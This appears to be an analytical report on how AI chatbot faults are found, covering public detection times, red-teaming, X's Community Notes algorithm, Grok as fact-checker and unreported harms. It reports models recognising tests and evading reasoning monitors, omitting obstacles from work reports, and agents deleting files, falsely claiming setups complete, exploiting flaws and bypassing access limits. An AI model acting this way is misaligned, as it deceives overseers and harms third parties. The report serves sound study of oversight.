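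| Fault and start | Public reports (time since start) | Acknowledgement (time since reports) | Fix (time since acknowledgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery: 24 April 2025 | By 27 April (3 days or less) | 27 April, change to system prompt (3 days or less) | 29 April, rollback complete (2 days) |
| Grok antisemitism: 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific | 8 July (hours) | 8 July (hours) | 8 July, replies paused (hours; 16 in all) |
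| Claude bugs: 5 August 2025 | During August; sharp rise on 29 August (24 days) | 2 September, first reversal (4 days after the rise) | 12 September, reversal on another model (10 days) |
| Grok undressing: no clear start; escalated in December 2025 | Late December (probably weeks) | 3 January 2026, Musk's warning to users (about a week) | 9 and 15 January, partial restrictions (6 and 12 days) |
| Claude Code decline: 4 March 2026 | Early March (days) | 7 April, first reversal (about a month); postmortem on 23 April | 20 April, last of three reversals (13 days) |

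How quickly the public reacts to a fault seems to depend at least as much on how suddenly it appears and how many people it reaches at once as on how offensive it is. Users noticed Grok's antisemitic posts within hours, and the diffuse loss of quality from the Claude bugs of 2025 only after weeks. But Claude Code users began complaining within days of a change that made its work slightly worse, because the change affected everyone who kept the default setting. The undressing requests were public and offensive from the start, yet they took weeks to become a scandal. They built up gradually, with no update to make one day's output visibly different from the last.

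Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and these five probably make the public look faster than it is, because they are all faults that somebody eventually noticed and a company addressed. Unreported faults have no report dates, so they can't be included in a table like this.

How long a fix took depended on whether the company had to find the cause first. OpenAI could go back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and xAI could stop Grok's replies without knowing what was wrong with them. Anthropic had to find its faults before it could undo them, and for Claude Code that meant separating the effects of three overlapping changes.

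Even when public attention makes a fault impossible to ignore, it cannot make a company give up a feature it wants to keep. The fault in the undressing case was easy to diagnose, since AI Forensics stresses that plain requests worked without any tricks. xAI had switched off Grok's replies within a day in July and could presumably have switched off image editing just as fast, but that would have meant withdrawing a feature that many people were using and that X went on to sell. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites reporting that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

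### What red-teaming finds before anyone is exposed

The public starts looking for faults only once a system is in use, so some people always encounter a fault before anyone can fix it. Even though the Grok incident of July 2025 lasted only 16 hours, people read praise of Hitler in that time. When red-teaming works, the fault is fixed before release and no users encounter it. Comparing hours of public detection with weeks of testing is therefore misleading.

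OpenAI found a danger of this kind when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its development more strictly and strengthened the protections against harmful use before release. Users could have discovered the same ability only through an actual break-in, as attackers or victims.

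Testers can also search for failures that ordinary users would almost never encounter. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary conversations. A tester who suspects the fault and tries to trigger it may succeed in an afternoon. A team that holds 1,000 ordinary conversations a day would wait 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, to see it once. A service with a million conversations a day would produce a case about every ten days, but if only one affected user in 100 posts about it, the first public report would take 1,000 days on average.

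Much of this search is now automatic. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacking program tries to get harmful help from the model, reads its answers and changes tactics over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Another test concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for an earlier model. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, a risk OpenAI can estimate from the test before a criminal makes those attempts.

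There is less information about how long testing takes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions internal and external attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, and a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, but gives no dates or durations. The best-dated interval comes from the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) of 26 June said the company would start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI had already done some testing before the preview, so the 13 days show roughly how long it held back the wider release, not how long red-teaming lasted.

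Longer testing would not necessarily have caught the faults in the table. Anthropic had tested Claude Code's length limit for several weeks, but only a broader set of evaluations revealed the harm. Another month of OpenAI's tests would not have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because none of them measured it.

Public use can improve safety tests, though the first people to encounter a fault still suffer its effects. OpenAI builds some of its safety evaluations from difficult conversations that real users had with earlier models, and it checks new models against jailbreaks that testers previously found.

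### Models that recognise a test

Pre-release testing assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, but a model that can tell the two apart might not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" (recognition that it is being tested) than the old one.

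Testers look for these signs partly in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. Only oversight gaming makes a score directly misleading, so more signs of awareness don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when nobody is testing it.

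A good test result is harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. If it refuses a harmful request, it may have done so because it always would, or because it recognised the test. OpenAI accepts the general point and added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such cards in detail, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that a new model with the same score as the last one is probably a step backwards.

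The chain of thought may not show whether a model knows it is being tested, because the model can know this without writing it down. Mowshowitz believes this was already true of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that this measure of control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

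This makes evidence from real use more valuable, because an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet has few signs of being a test. The five faults in the table came from changes to training, instructions, features and servers, and there is no sign that a model behaved well for testers and badly for everyone else in any of those cases. If that starts to happen, users may be the first to notice, provided the difference shows in the answers they get.

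Some faults will not show up in user complaints. In OpenAI's tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. A user who receives such a report sees a completed task and has no reason to complain, but a tester who planted the obstacle knows the report should have mentioned it.

Companies can also gather evidence from real use without waiting for complaints. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began automatically monitoring all tool use by the public version for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its developers or users intended. This can catch a harmful action that the user never notices. But OpenAI chooses what the monitor looks for, and outsiders see only the findings it decides to publish.

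## What do volunteer fact-checkers add?

Volunteer fact-checkers deal with individual claims, so they can correct a chatbot's false statement without knowing which update or bug produced it. Most of the evidence about them comes from X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar schemes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule makes the displayed notes fairly trustworthy but also scarce and slow to appear, and they cover very little of what chatbots write.

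### From a proposed note to a displayed one

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people need a six-month history on X and a verified phone number to join. They start by rating other people's notes and in time earn the right to write their own. A note is a short text, usually with links to sources, and its writer labels the post either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0.

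A bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, then turns the ratings into a score. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the model behind it, which predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

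The general average reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and leniency is how much more generous one rater is than the rest. The positions lie on a viewpoint scale that the software learns from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. X's software uses a single dimension for this scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). In practice, the scale closely follows the left-right divide, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

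The predicted rating rises when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, because the product of their positions is positive, and falls when they are on opposite sides. The product therefore accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and the remaining support is the note's helpfulness. The software estimates the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far and repeats the calculation every hour.

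Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a position of +1 and 20 have −1. The general average is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 people at +1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average rating from the 20 people at −1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Note's position | 0.40 | 0 |
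| Note's helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Note A has the higher average because the side that likes it has more raters. The model accounts for the disagreement between the two sides by giving the note a position of 0.40, so its predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.95 from one side and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.15 from the other. The sides don't split over Note B, so all its support above the general average counts as helpfulness. Note B therefore passes the main threshold for display, which is 0.40, while Note A falls short with a helpfulness of 0.35.

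The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as position. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty acts like adding about nine ratings with no support to every note. In the example, it lowers the two scores to about 0.31 and 0.44 without changing the result. It matters more for notes with few ratings. To score 0.40, a note with 100 ratings needs average support of 0.44 beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, while a note with ten ratings needs 0.76.

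As of November 2026, a note qualifies for display if it has a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes several smaller checks. A note with a helpfulness score of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), and one with a score in between needs more ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), writing from inside the Community Notes team in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to qualify. Its status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

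These thresholds are only part of X's rule for displaying notes. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can approve notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main model, only 59 per cent of the notes X had displayed passed both thresholds, though the rebuilt model matches the original only moderately well.

### The case for requiring agreement

The bridging algorithm stops the side with more active raters from deciding what everyone sees, as it could under a simple majority vote. The notes that get through appear to be good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. X also shows some notes to users at random, which brings in people who did not come across the post in their own feed. About 91 per cent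 of these people's clear verdicts on displayed notes were "helpful".

Agreement between two camps still doesn't prove that a note is accurate, since both can make the same mistake. A true note may also fail because one camp dislikes it. Medical evidence was plentiful for the vaccine notes, so their accuracy may not carry over to breaking news.

The other advantage is that outsiders can inspect the whole system. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used the October 2026 release, which contained more than 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings. Anyone with enough computing power can examine why a note appeared or test a different rule on the same ratings, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

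Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote 58 per cent of all notes. In the public audits of Twitter's image crop and similar systems, by contrast, most participants posted only once. A small group of regulars can build up skill, but it may include no one who follows certain subjects.

### How often and how late notes appear

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X displayed 91,670 of them, or about 11 per cent. Studies of earlier periods found rates between 10 and 11.5 per cent. Many of the rest do not deserve display, and some are on posts that have a better note, but others get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that failed only on the main helpfulness score, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that group, 44 per cent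 received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

The notes that do appear arrive late. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the non-profit research group ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful note. Most of a post's viewers see it in the first few hours. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues give an average delay of 65.7 hours, which does not conflict with ISD's figure because a few very late notes can raise an average far above the median.

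X could display more notes by requiring less evidence. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already displayed. Adding this rule to X's own would have displayed 39 per cent more notes, based on past ratings. Random raters liked the extra notes about as much as those that only X's rule approved. However, notes that both rules approved would have appeared only a median of 0.9 hours sooner, and the proposed rule would make it easier for an organised group to promote a note. ISD says that displaying notes more often, especially on controversial subjects, could erode the trust that makes them useful.

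Notes can also disappear after X displays them. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, it received many ratings. People with views similar to the writer's added support, while people with opposing views increasingly rated the note unhelpful. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than others.

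Some of these notes may have been wrong and rightly removed. But the researchers' simulations suggest that the opposing raters' reaction played a substantial part, so a reader cannot take a note's disappearance as evidence that it was false. X has since changed its scoring, so the current rate may differ.

### Posts that users asked Grok to check

People on X who doubt a post can get an answer much sooner by replying "@grok is this true?" Wack and Warren sampled such requests from January and February 2026 and looked up the posts they asked about in the Community Notes data. They excluded posts that were replies, since notes rarely address those, which left 29,294 posts.

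Contributors had written no note on 84.4 per cent of these posts. Only 968 posts, or 3.3 per cent, had a displayed note, and on just 55 of them the note appeared before the first request to Grok. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that request, while Grok's median answer took 59 seconds.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a similar gap in posts from a year earlier. Of 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about between March and May 2025, for any purpose, 4.9 per cent had a note. Among the posts where people wanted a claim verified, 10 per cent had a note and 2.2 per cent had a helpful one. Across all the posts, the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post.

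A post without a displayed note may be true, and contributors may already have checked it. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. X never displays a note that confirms a post, even if raters like the note, so the public saw none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on the sampled posts. A fairer measure is the share of false posts that had a displayed note. Among posts that Grok judged false, that share was 7 per cent, which is better than 3.3 per cent but still low, and it depends on Grok's verdicts being right.

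Grok's replies and displayed notes reach different people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, so Grok mostly informed the person who asked. A displayed note appears under the original post, where later readers will see it. Grok's replies are faster but do not replace the notes, because most people who see a false post will never see Grok's answer to someone else's question about it.

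### Can notes correct a chatbot?

X tells contributors that they can leave notes on any post, which would include Grok's. But Grok mostly posts replies, and replies hardly ever get a displayed note. Wack and Warren's original sample included 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, and only one of them had a displayed note.

Other users wrote those replies, so the figure does not directly measure how often contributors correct Grok. It is still reasonable to infer that Grok's own answers go largely unchecked, because a note needs about ten ratings, and an answer that 44 people have seen is unlikely to attract a writer and ten raters with differing views. Grok's most notorious answers, such as those praising Hitler in July 2025, reach far more people and are more likely to get a note.

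Notes also work for only some of the faults that users have found. A note can correct a wrong date or an invented quotation, but it is little use against GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, which did harm even when nobody believed anything false. A note on one of Grok's replies also does not change the model, so the next person who asks may get the same wrong answer.

Volunteers cannot check the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots give in private conversations. If a user posts a false answer on X, they can correct that post, but someone who gets the same answer in the app will not see the correction.

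### How accurate is Grok as a fact-checker?

Volunteers rarely check Grok's answers, which would matter less if those answers were nearly always right. The best available comparison of Grok with professional fact-checkers comes from a study by Renault, Mosleh and colleagues, which Wack and Warren describe. Three professionals rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, an older version, agreed with a given professional 57.9 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time.

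Grok thus agreed with a professional almost as often as two professionals agreed with each other. The experts disagreed on many posts, so Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42 per cent. But this does not show that Grok is as reliable as they are, because two checkers can agree with a third equally often and still make quite different mistakes, and 188 posts are too few to reveal an error confined to one subject.

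Wack and Warren ran a larger check with Perplexity, another AI system, which searches the web before answering. Where Perplexity gave a verdict, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. These figures look better, but the two systems may share errors, in which case their agreement overstates how often they are right.

Users often cannot check Grok's answers from the text alone. Only 30 per cent of the answers in the sample named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

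Grok's errors can also spread more widely than a volunteer's. A biased contributor affects only their own notes and ratings, and raters from the other side may block the notes. But a change to Grok's system prompt can affect answers everywhere at once, as in the "white genocide" episode of May 2025, which could not have been predicted from Grok's accuracy the week before.

### AI systems that write the notes

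Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI systems to Community Notes to propose notes alongside volunteers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended this arrangement, in which both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them.

An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. Automatic checks look for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. The writer's daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500.

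The most productive writer is X's own Community Writer, which is built on Grok. Miller and colleagues, who have an interest in its success because they work for Musk's company SpaceXAI, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the displayed ones, while its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no note by a human writer, so on many posts volunteers now only rate notes. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026.

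The Community Writer is designed to write notes that raters will like. One of its two writing models had extra training on what people found helpful in the past. Other models predict whether a draft will succeed, and the system may delete a note after only three ratings if failure looks likely. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, but it may also remove accurate notes that get poor first ratings.

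OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that a model trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. The danger is smaller here because a note has to satisfy opposing camps, so flattering one of them is not enough. However, a confident mistake could still pass if neither camp recognises it.

Li and Bakker ran the most careful independent test. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Among raters in the political centre, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and it shrank faster on the right than on the left.

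Yet X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, against 18 per cent of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many qualified for display was too small to rule out chance.

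Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language. They were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. On posts about AI-generated content, which are the most relevant to chatbots' faults, the AI writer had little or no advantage. The study measured whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate.

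Asking people to improve AI drafts has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all of these notes up to 5 May. People's suggestions did make the notes more helpful, but only 1.8 per cent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9 per cent of human notes. The median collaborative note had five raters, usually too few for a note to be displayed, and most people who rated a first version did not return for the second. Still, about three-quarters of the posts had no other note.

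This makes the checking partly circular. When users ask Grok whether a post is true, their requests help determine which posts AI writers see. The Community Writer may then use Grok to research the post, draft a note and judge the draft. Even Li and Bakker's independent system used Grok for research, although an OpenAI model wrote the text. In their study, 2.6 per cent of the notes written by humans also linked to Grok. If Grok is wrong about a claim, it could give a user the wrong answer and then introduce the same error into a note that appears to confirm that answer.

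Human raters are the main safeguard against this, but the safeguard works only if they check the sources instead of asking Grok. Notes still contradict Grok. Wack and Warren examined 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and 57 per cent called the post's central claim false. They used another AI model, Claude, to sort the notes, and nobody checked the results.

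## Which failures does the public not see or report?

Volunteers can check only what somebody posts, and users can post only what they have noticed. Some faults therefore fall into a coverage gap, a class of failures that produces few or no public reports, however common or serious it is. Four quantities determine how many reports to expect:

expected public reports = conversations × share with the fault × chance that a user notices × chance that a user who notices posts

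In this invented example, a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000. Of the users who notice the fault, 1 in 1,000 posts about it. The two columns below differ only in how many users notice it.

| | Half of users notice | 1 in 100 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the fault | 10,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
| Users who notice | 5,000 a day | 100 a day |
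| Public posts | 5 a day | 1 in ten days |
| Affected conversations for each post | 2,000 | 100,000 |

Strangers soon see a pattern to discuss when there are five posts a day, but one post every ten days looks like one person's bad luck, even if the fault is just as common. The last row depends only on the chances that a user notices the fault and posts about it, so it would be the same for a smaller service or a rarer fault, though the first post would take longer to appear.

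Nobody can estimate the number of failures from the number of complaints without knowing how likely users are to notice a failure and how likely those who notice are to complain. For example, 9 in 10 users might notice slow replies, and 1 in 100 of those might complain. Only 1 in 100 might notice a wrong dose in medical advice, and 1 in 1,000 of those might complain. Wrong doses would then have to be 900 times as common as slow replies to draw as many complaints.

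### Errors that users do not notice

People usually ask when they must register to vote because they don't know, so they would struggle to spot a wrong answer. The day before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The figures came from an ongoing study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

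Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one example, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them would discover the error only after losing the chance to register, and might never connect the error with the chatbot.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through the API. The concern is fair because Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between API and app, but the non-profit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

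*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study that had collected 151,872 chatbot answers on 63 contested races by late October. Any one voter sees only a handful of answers, usually from one chatbot, and has nothing to compare them with.

An earlier test shows how researchers get round this problem. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models questions about ten states in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Before judging the 2,400 responses, they used official sources to compile full answers to the ordinary voter questions. Of the English replies to those questions, 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Another 16 per cent were unclear or left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity.

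The omissions are harder for a user to detect than the errors. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late, which anyone could catch by checking a news site. But an answer that leaves out a required step may contain only true statements. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes over elections, so these rates are probably higher than the national average.

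*The Washington Post* gave six chatbots a harder task, writing voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. A voter would notice that error at the polling station because the race would not be on the ballot. The chatbots also failed to identify the address's congressional district 48 per cent of the time, which a voter who did not know the district might overlook.

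A single user cannot see some faults because they are differences in how a system treats different users. NPR posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When NPR asked again or said the voter was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The test used few prompts, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, independent voters would see only a refusal, while the others would get the list they wanted and have no reason to complain.

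OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of the American conversations with Claude that it sampled in one week of September. Such requests are rare, but at that rate there would be about 1,000 in every 10 million conversations. Anthropic could take that sample because it holds the conversations. Outsiders don't, so they can count wrong answers in a test but can't tell how many voters received one.

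Flattery is hard to notice because users enjoy it. A milder version of the flattering GPT-4o might make people overconfident in their plans for months without any of them suspecting a problem.

### Conversations that people keep to themselves

In other cases the user knows that something went wrong but doesn't want to tell anyone. A post about a chatbot's bad advice on an affair, a debt or a mental illness also reveals the affair, debt or illness. A company whose employee has pasted customers' details into a chatbot also has legal and commercial reasons to stay quiet.

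Anonymity helps people report sensitive incidents. Rowe and colleagues, in the study of Reddit described below, quote a user who had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, later deleted the account, and was "terrified" that the chats would leak. Another user described a junior colleague pasting more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. The first user described the fear without revealing the conversation, and the second report came from a witness, not from the employee or the company. An outsider would find it hard to verify either post.

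A user who dies after talking to a chatbot cannot report the conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They had found his long exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone after his death, and their complaint alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. The public learned of the conversations only because his parents could open the phone, recognised what they were reading and were willing to make it public. If any of these conditions is not met, the public may never learn of a case.

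Lawsuits produce evidence that social media posts rarely provide, including full conversations and sworn testimony. But lawsuits are slow, and only a small and unusual share of cases reaches court.

### What people do post: 5.7 million entries from Reddit

The broadest evidence of which failures people do report comes from Rowe and colleagues, who collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 from the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about harm from AI. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts that described such harm, counting anxiety and distress as well as material damage. To draw categories from the posts rather than from an existing list of risks, they had the model extract short descriptions of each complaint, merge those that meant the same thing and sort the 20,000 most common into a hierarchy.

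The result has 12 categories, divided into 47 narrower ones:

- **Faults in how the AI works:** inaccurate or invented answers; errors by autonomous agents; technical failures.
- **Harm to people's rights, money or minds:** bias and discrimination; privacy violations; financial harm; infringement of copyright; psychological distress.
- **Misuse and security:** misleading or manipulated content; security weaknesses and attacks.
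- **Trouble with the service:** unfair moderation or lack of appeal; general frustration.

The 12 categories come from the study, and the four headings are added here for convenience. General frustration was the largest category, with 45 per cent of posts, followed by inaccurate answers with 16 per cent and psychological distress with 14 per cent. A post could belong to several categories. Much of the frustration concerned routine problems such as subscriptions and interrupted work.

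To check the filter, two researchers read 100 posts, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. Its precision was 0.70, so about 35 of the 50 accepted posts described harm from AI. If that rate holds for all 575,000 accepted posts, about 170,000 of them do not describe such harm. The researchers tolerated many false positives to avoid missing unusual complaints, and relied on the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts.

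The filter's recall, the share of genuine posts that it accepted, was 0.97, which implies that it missed one genuine post among the 50 rejected posts in the sample. This recall figure is probably too high, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while in the whole collection rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. If 1 in 50 of all the rejected posts was genuine, the filter missed roughly 100,000, and its recall was closer to 0.80. The loss would be smaller if many of the 5.7 million posts were under 50 words long, because the researchers removed those before filtering. Neither estimate is precise, because both rely on a single missed post.

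Rowe and colleagues then compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 kinds of risk that experts compiled from published research. The Reddit categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3.

| Match with the MIT list | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 13 | Well-known risks of everyday use |
| Partly covered | 8 | Cyberattacks, but not weapons development; opaque platforms, but not the difficulty of interpreting models |
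| Not covered | 3 | Concentration of power; the welfare and rights of AI systems |

Reddit users had written about some of the missing subjects, but too rarely for those subjects to get their own categories. The method ranks complaints by how many posts mention them, so it leaves out a grave risk that comes up only a few dozen times. More than 70 per cent of the posts concerned harm to the person writing. Users can report a wrong tax calculation from personal experience, but not a concentration of power, which nobody can observe in a chat window.

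The comparison also doesn't show what share of actual cases people discuss, even for the 13 covered items. The researchers matched the names and descriptions of categories, so a match shows only that people discuss that kind of harm.

The posts also described harms that the MIT list lacked, such as the extra work employees face when managers impose AI tools too early. Another, grief at losing an AI companion, accounted for about 8,500 posts. Experts drawing up a list in advance could easily have dismissed that grief as trivial or not thought of it.

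All five researchers had ties to Google, whose Gemini is one of the chatbots people complain about. The lead author, of the University of Edinburgh, did the work as a student researcher at Google, and a version of Gemini filtered and sorted the posts. Nothing in the results suggests that this favoured Google, and the researchers plan to release their data and instructions, which would let others repeat the analysis with a different model. They acknowledge that their position in the industry drew them towards harms that a design change could fix.

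### Languages and groups missing from the forums

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues warn that their categories probably underrepresent harm to older people, women, marginalised communities and people who do not speak English. They also did not systematically test how well Gemini handled posts in languages other than English, so it may have missed complaints written in those languages.

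The test of election answers suggests that this matters. De la Fuente and her colleagues found that 71 per cent of English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete, against 55 per cent of Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 7 percentage points lower than in English, while Muse Spark scored 38 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in English. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12 per cent of the English answers and 18 per cent of the Spanish ones. Differences in marking could have produced part of the gap, so the researchers re-read 300 answers where the two languages had diverged most, comparing them side by side.

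A group can get outdated or wrong answers more often than others and still make very few of the complaints. Suppose people ask 900 questions about voting in English and 100 in Spanish. At the rates above, English speakers get 108 outdated or wrong answers and Spanish speakers get 18, or 14 per cent of the total. If Spanish speakers are a tenth as likely to complain about such an answer on a forum that developers read, they will make less than 2 per cent of the complaints. The one-tenth figure is invented, but some difference of this kind is likely wherever developers mainly read English-language forums.

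The people who do post may also be unaware of the errors. A developer who uses ChatGPT only in English won't see that it leaves out a step when it answers in Spanish.

### Actions that no user sees

The formula starts with a conversation and assumes that a person might notice a failure. But an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using websites, files and other software, can do harm without anyone watching.

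Users notice when an AI system harms them. One Reddit user in the study by Rowe and colleagues found that an agent had deleted everything in their home directory. Another learned only by testing it that a system the agent had repeatedly called "connected" and "fully set up" had never been set up. Posts about agents taking unwanted actions and about related security problems rose steeply in early 2026.

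Harm to strangers is less likely to be discovered, because the person who gave the agent its task may get what they asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

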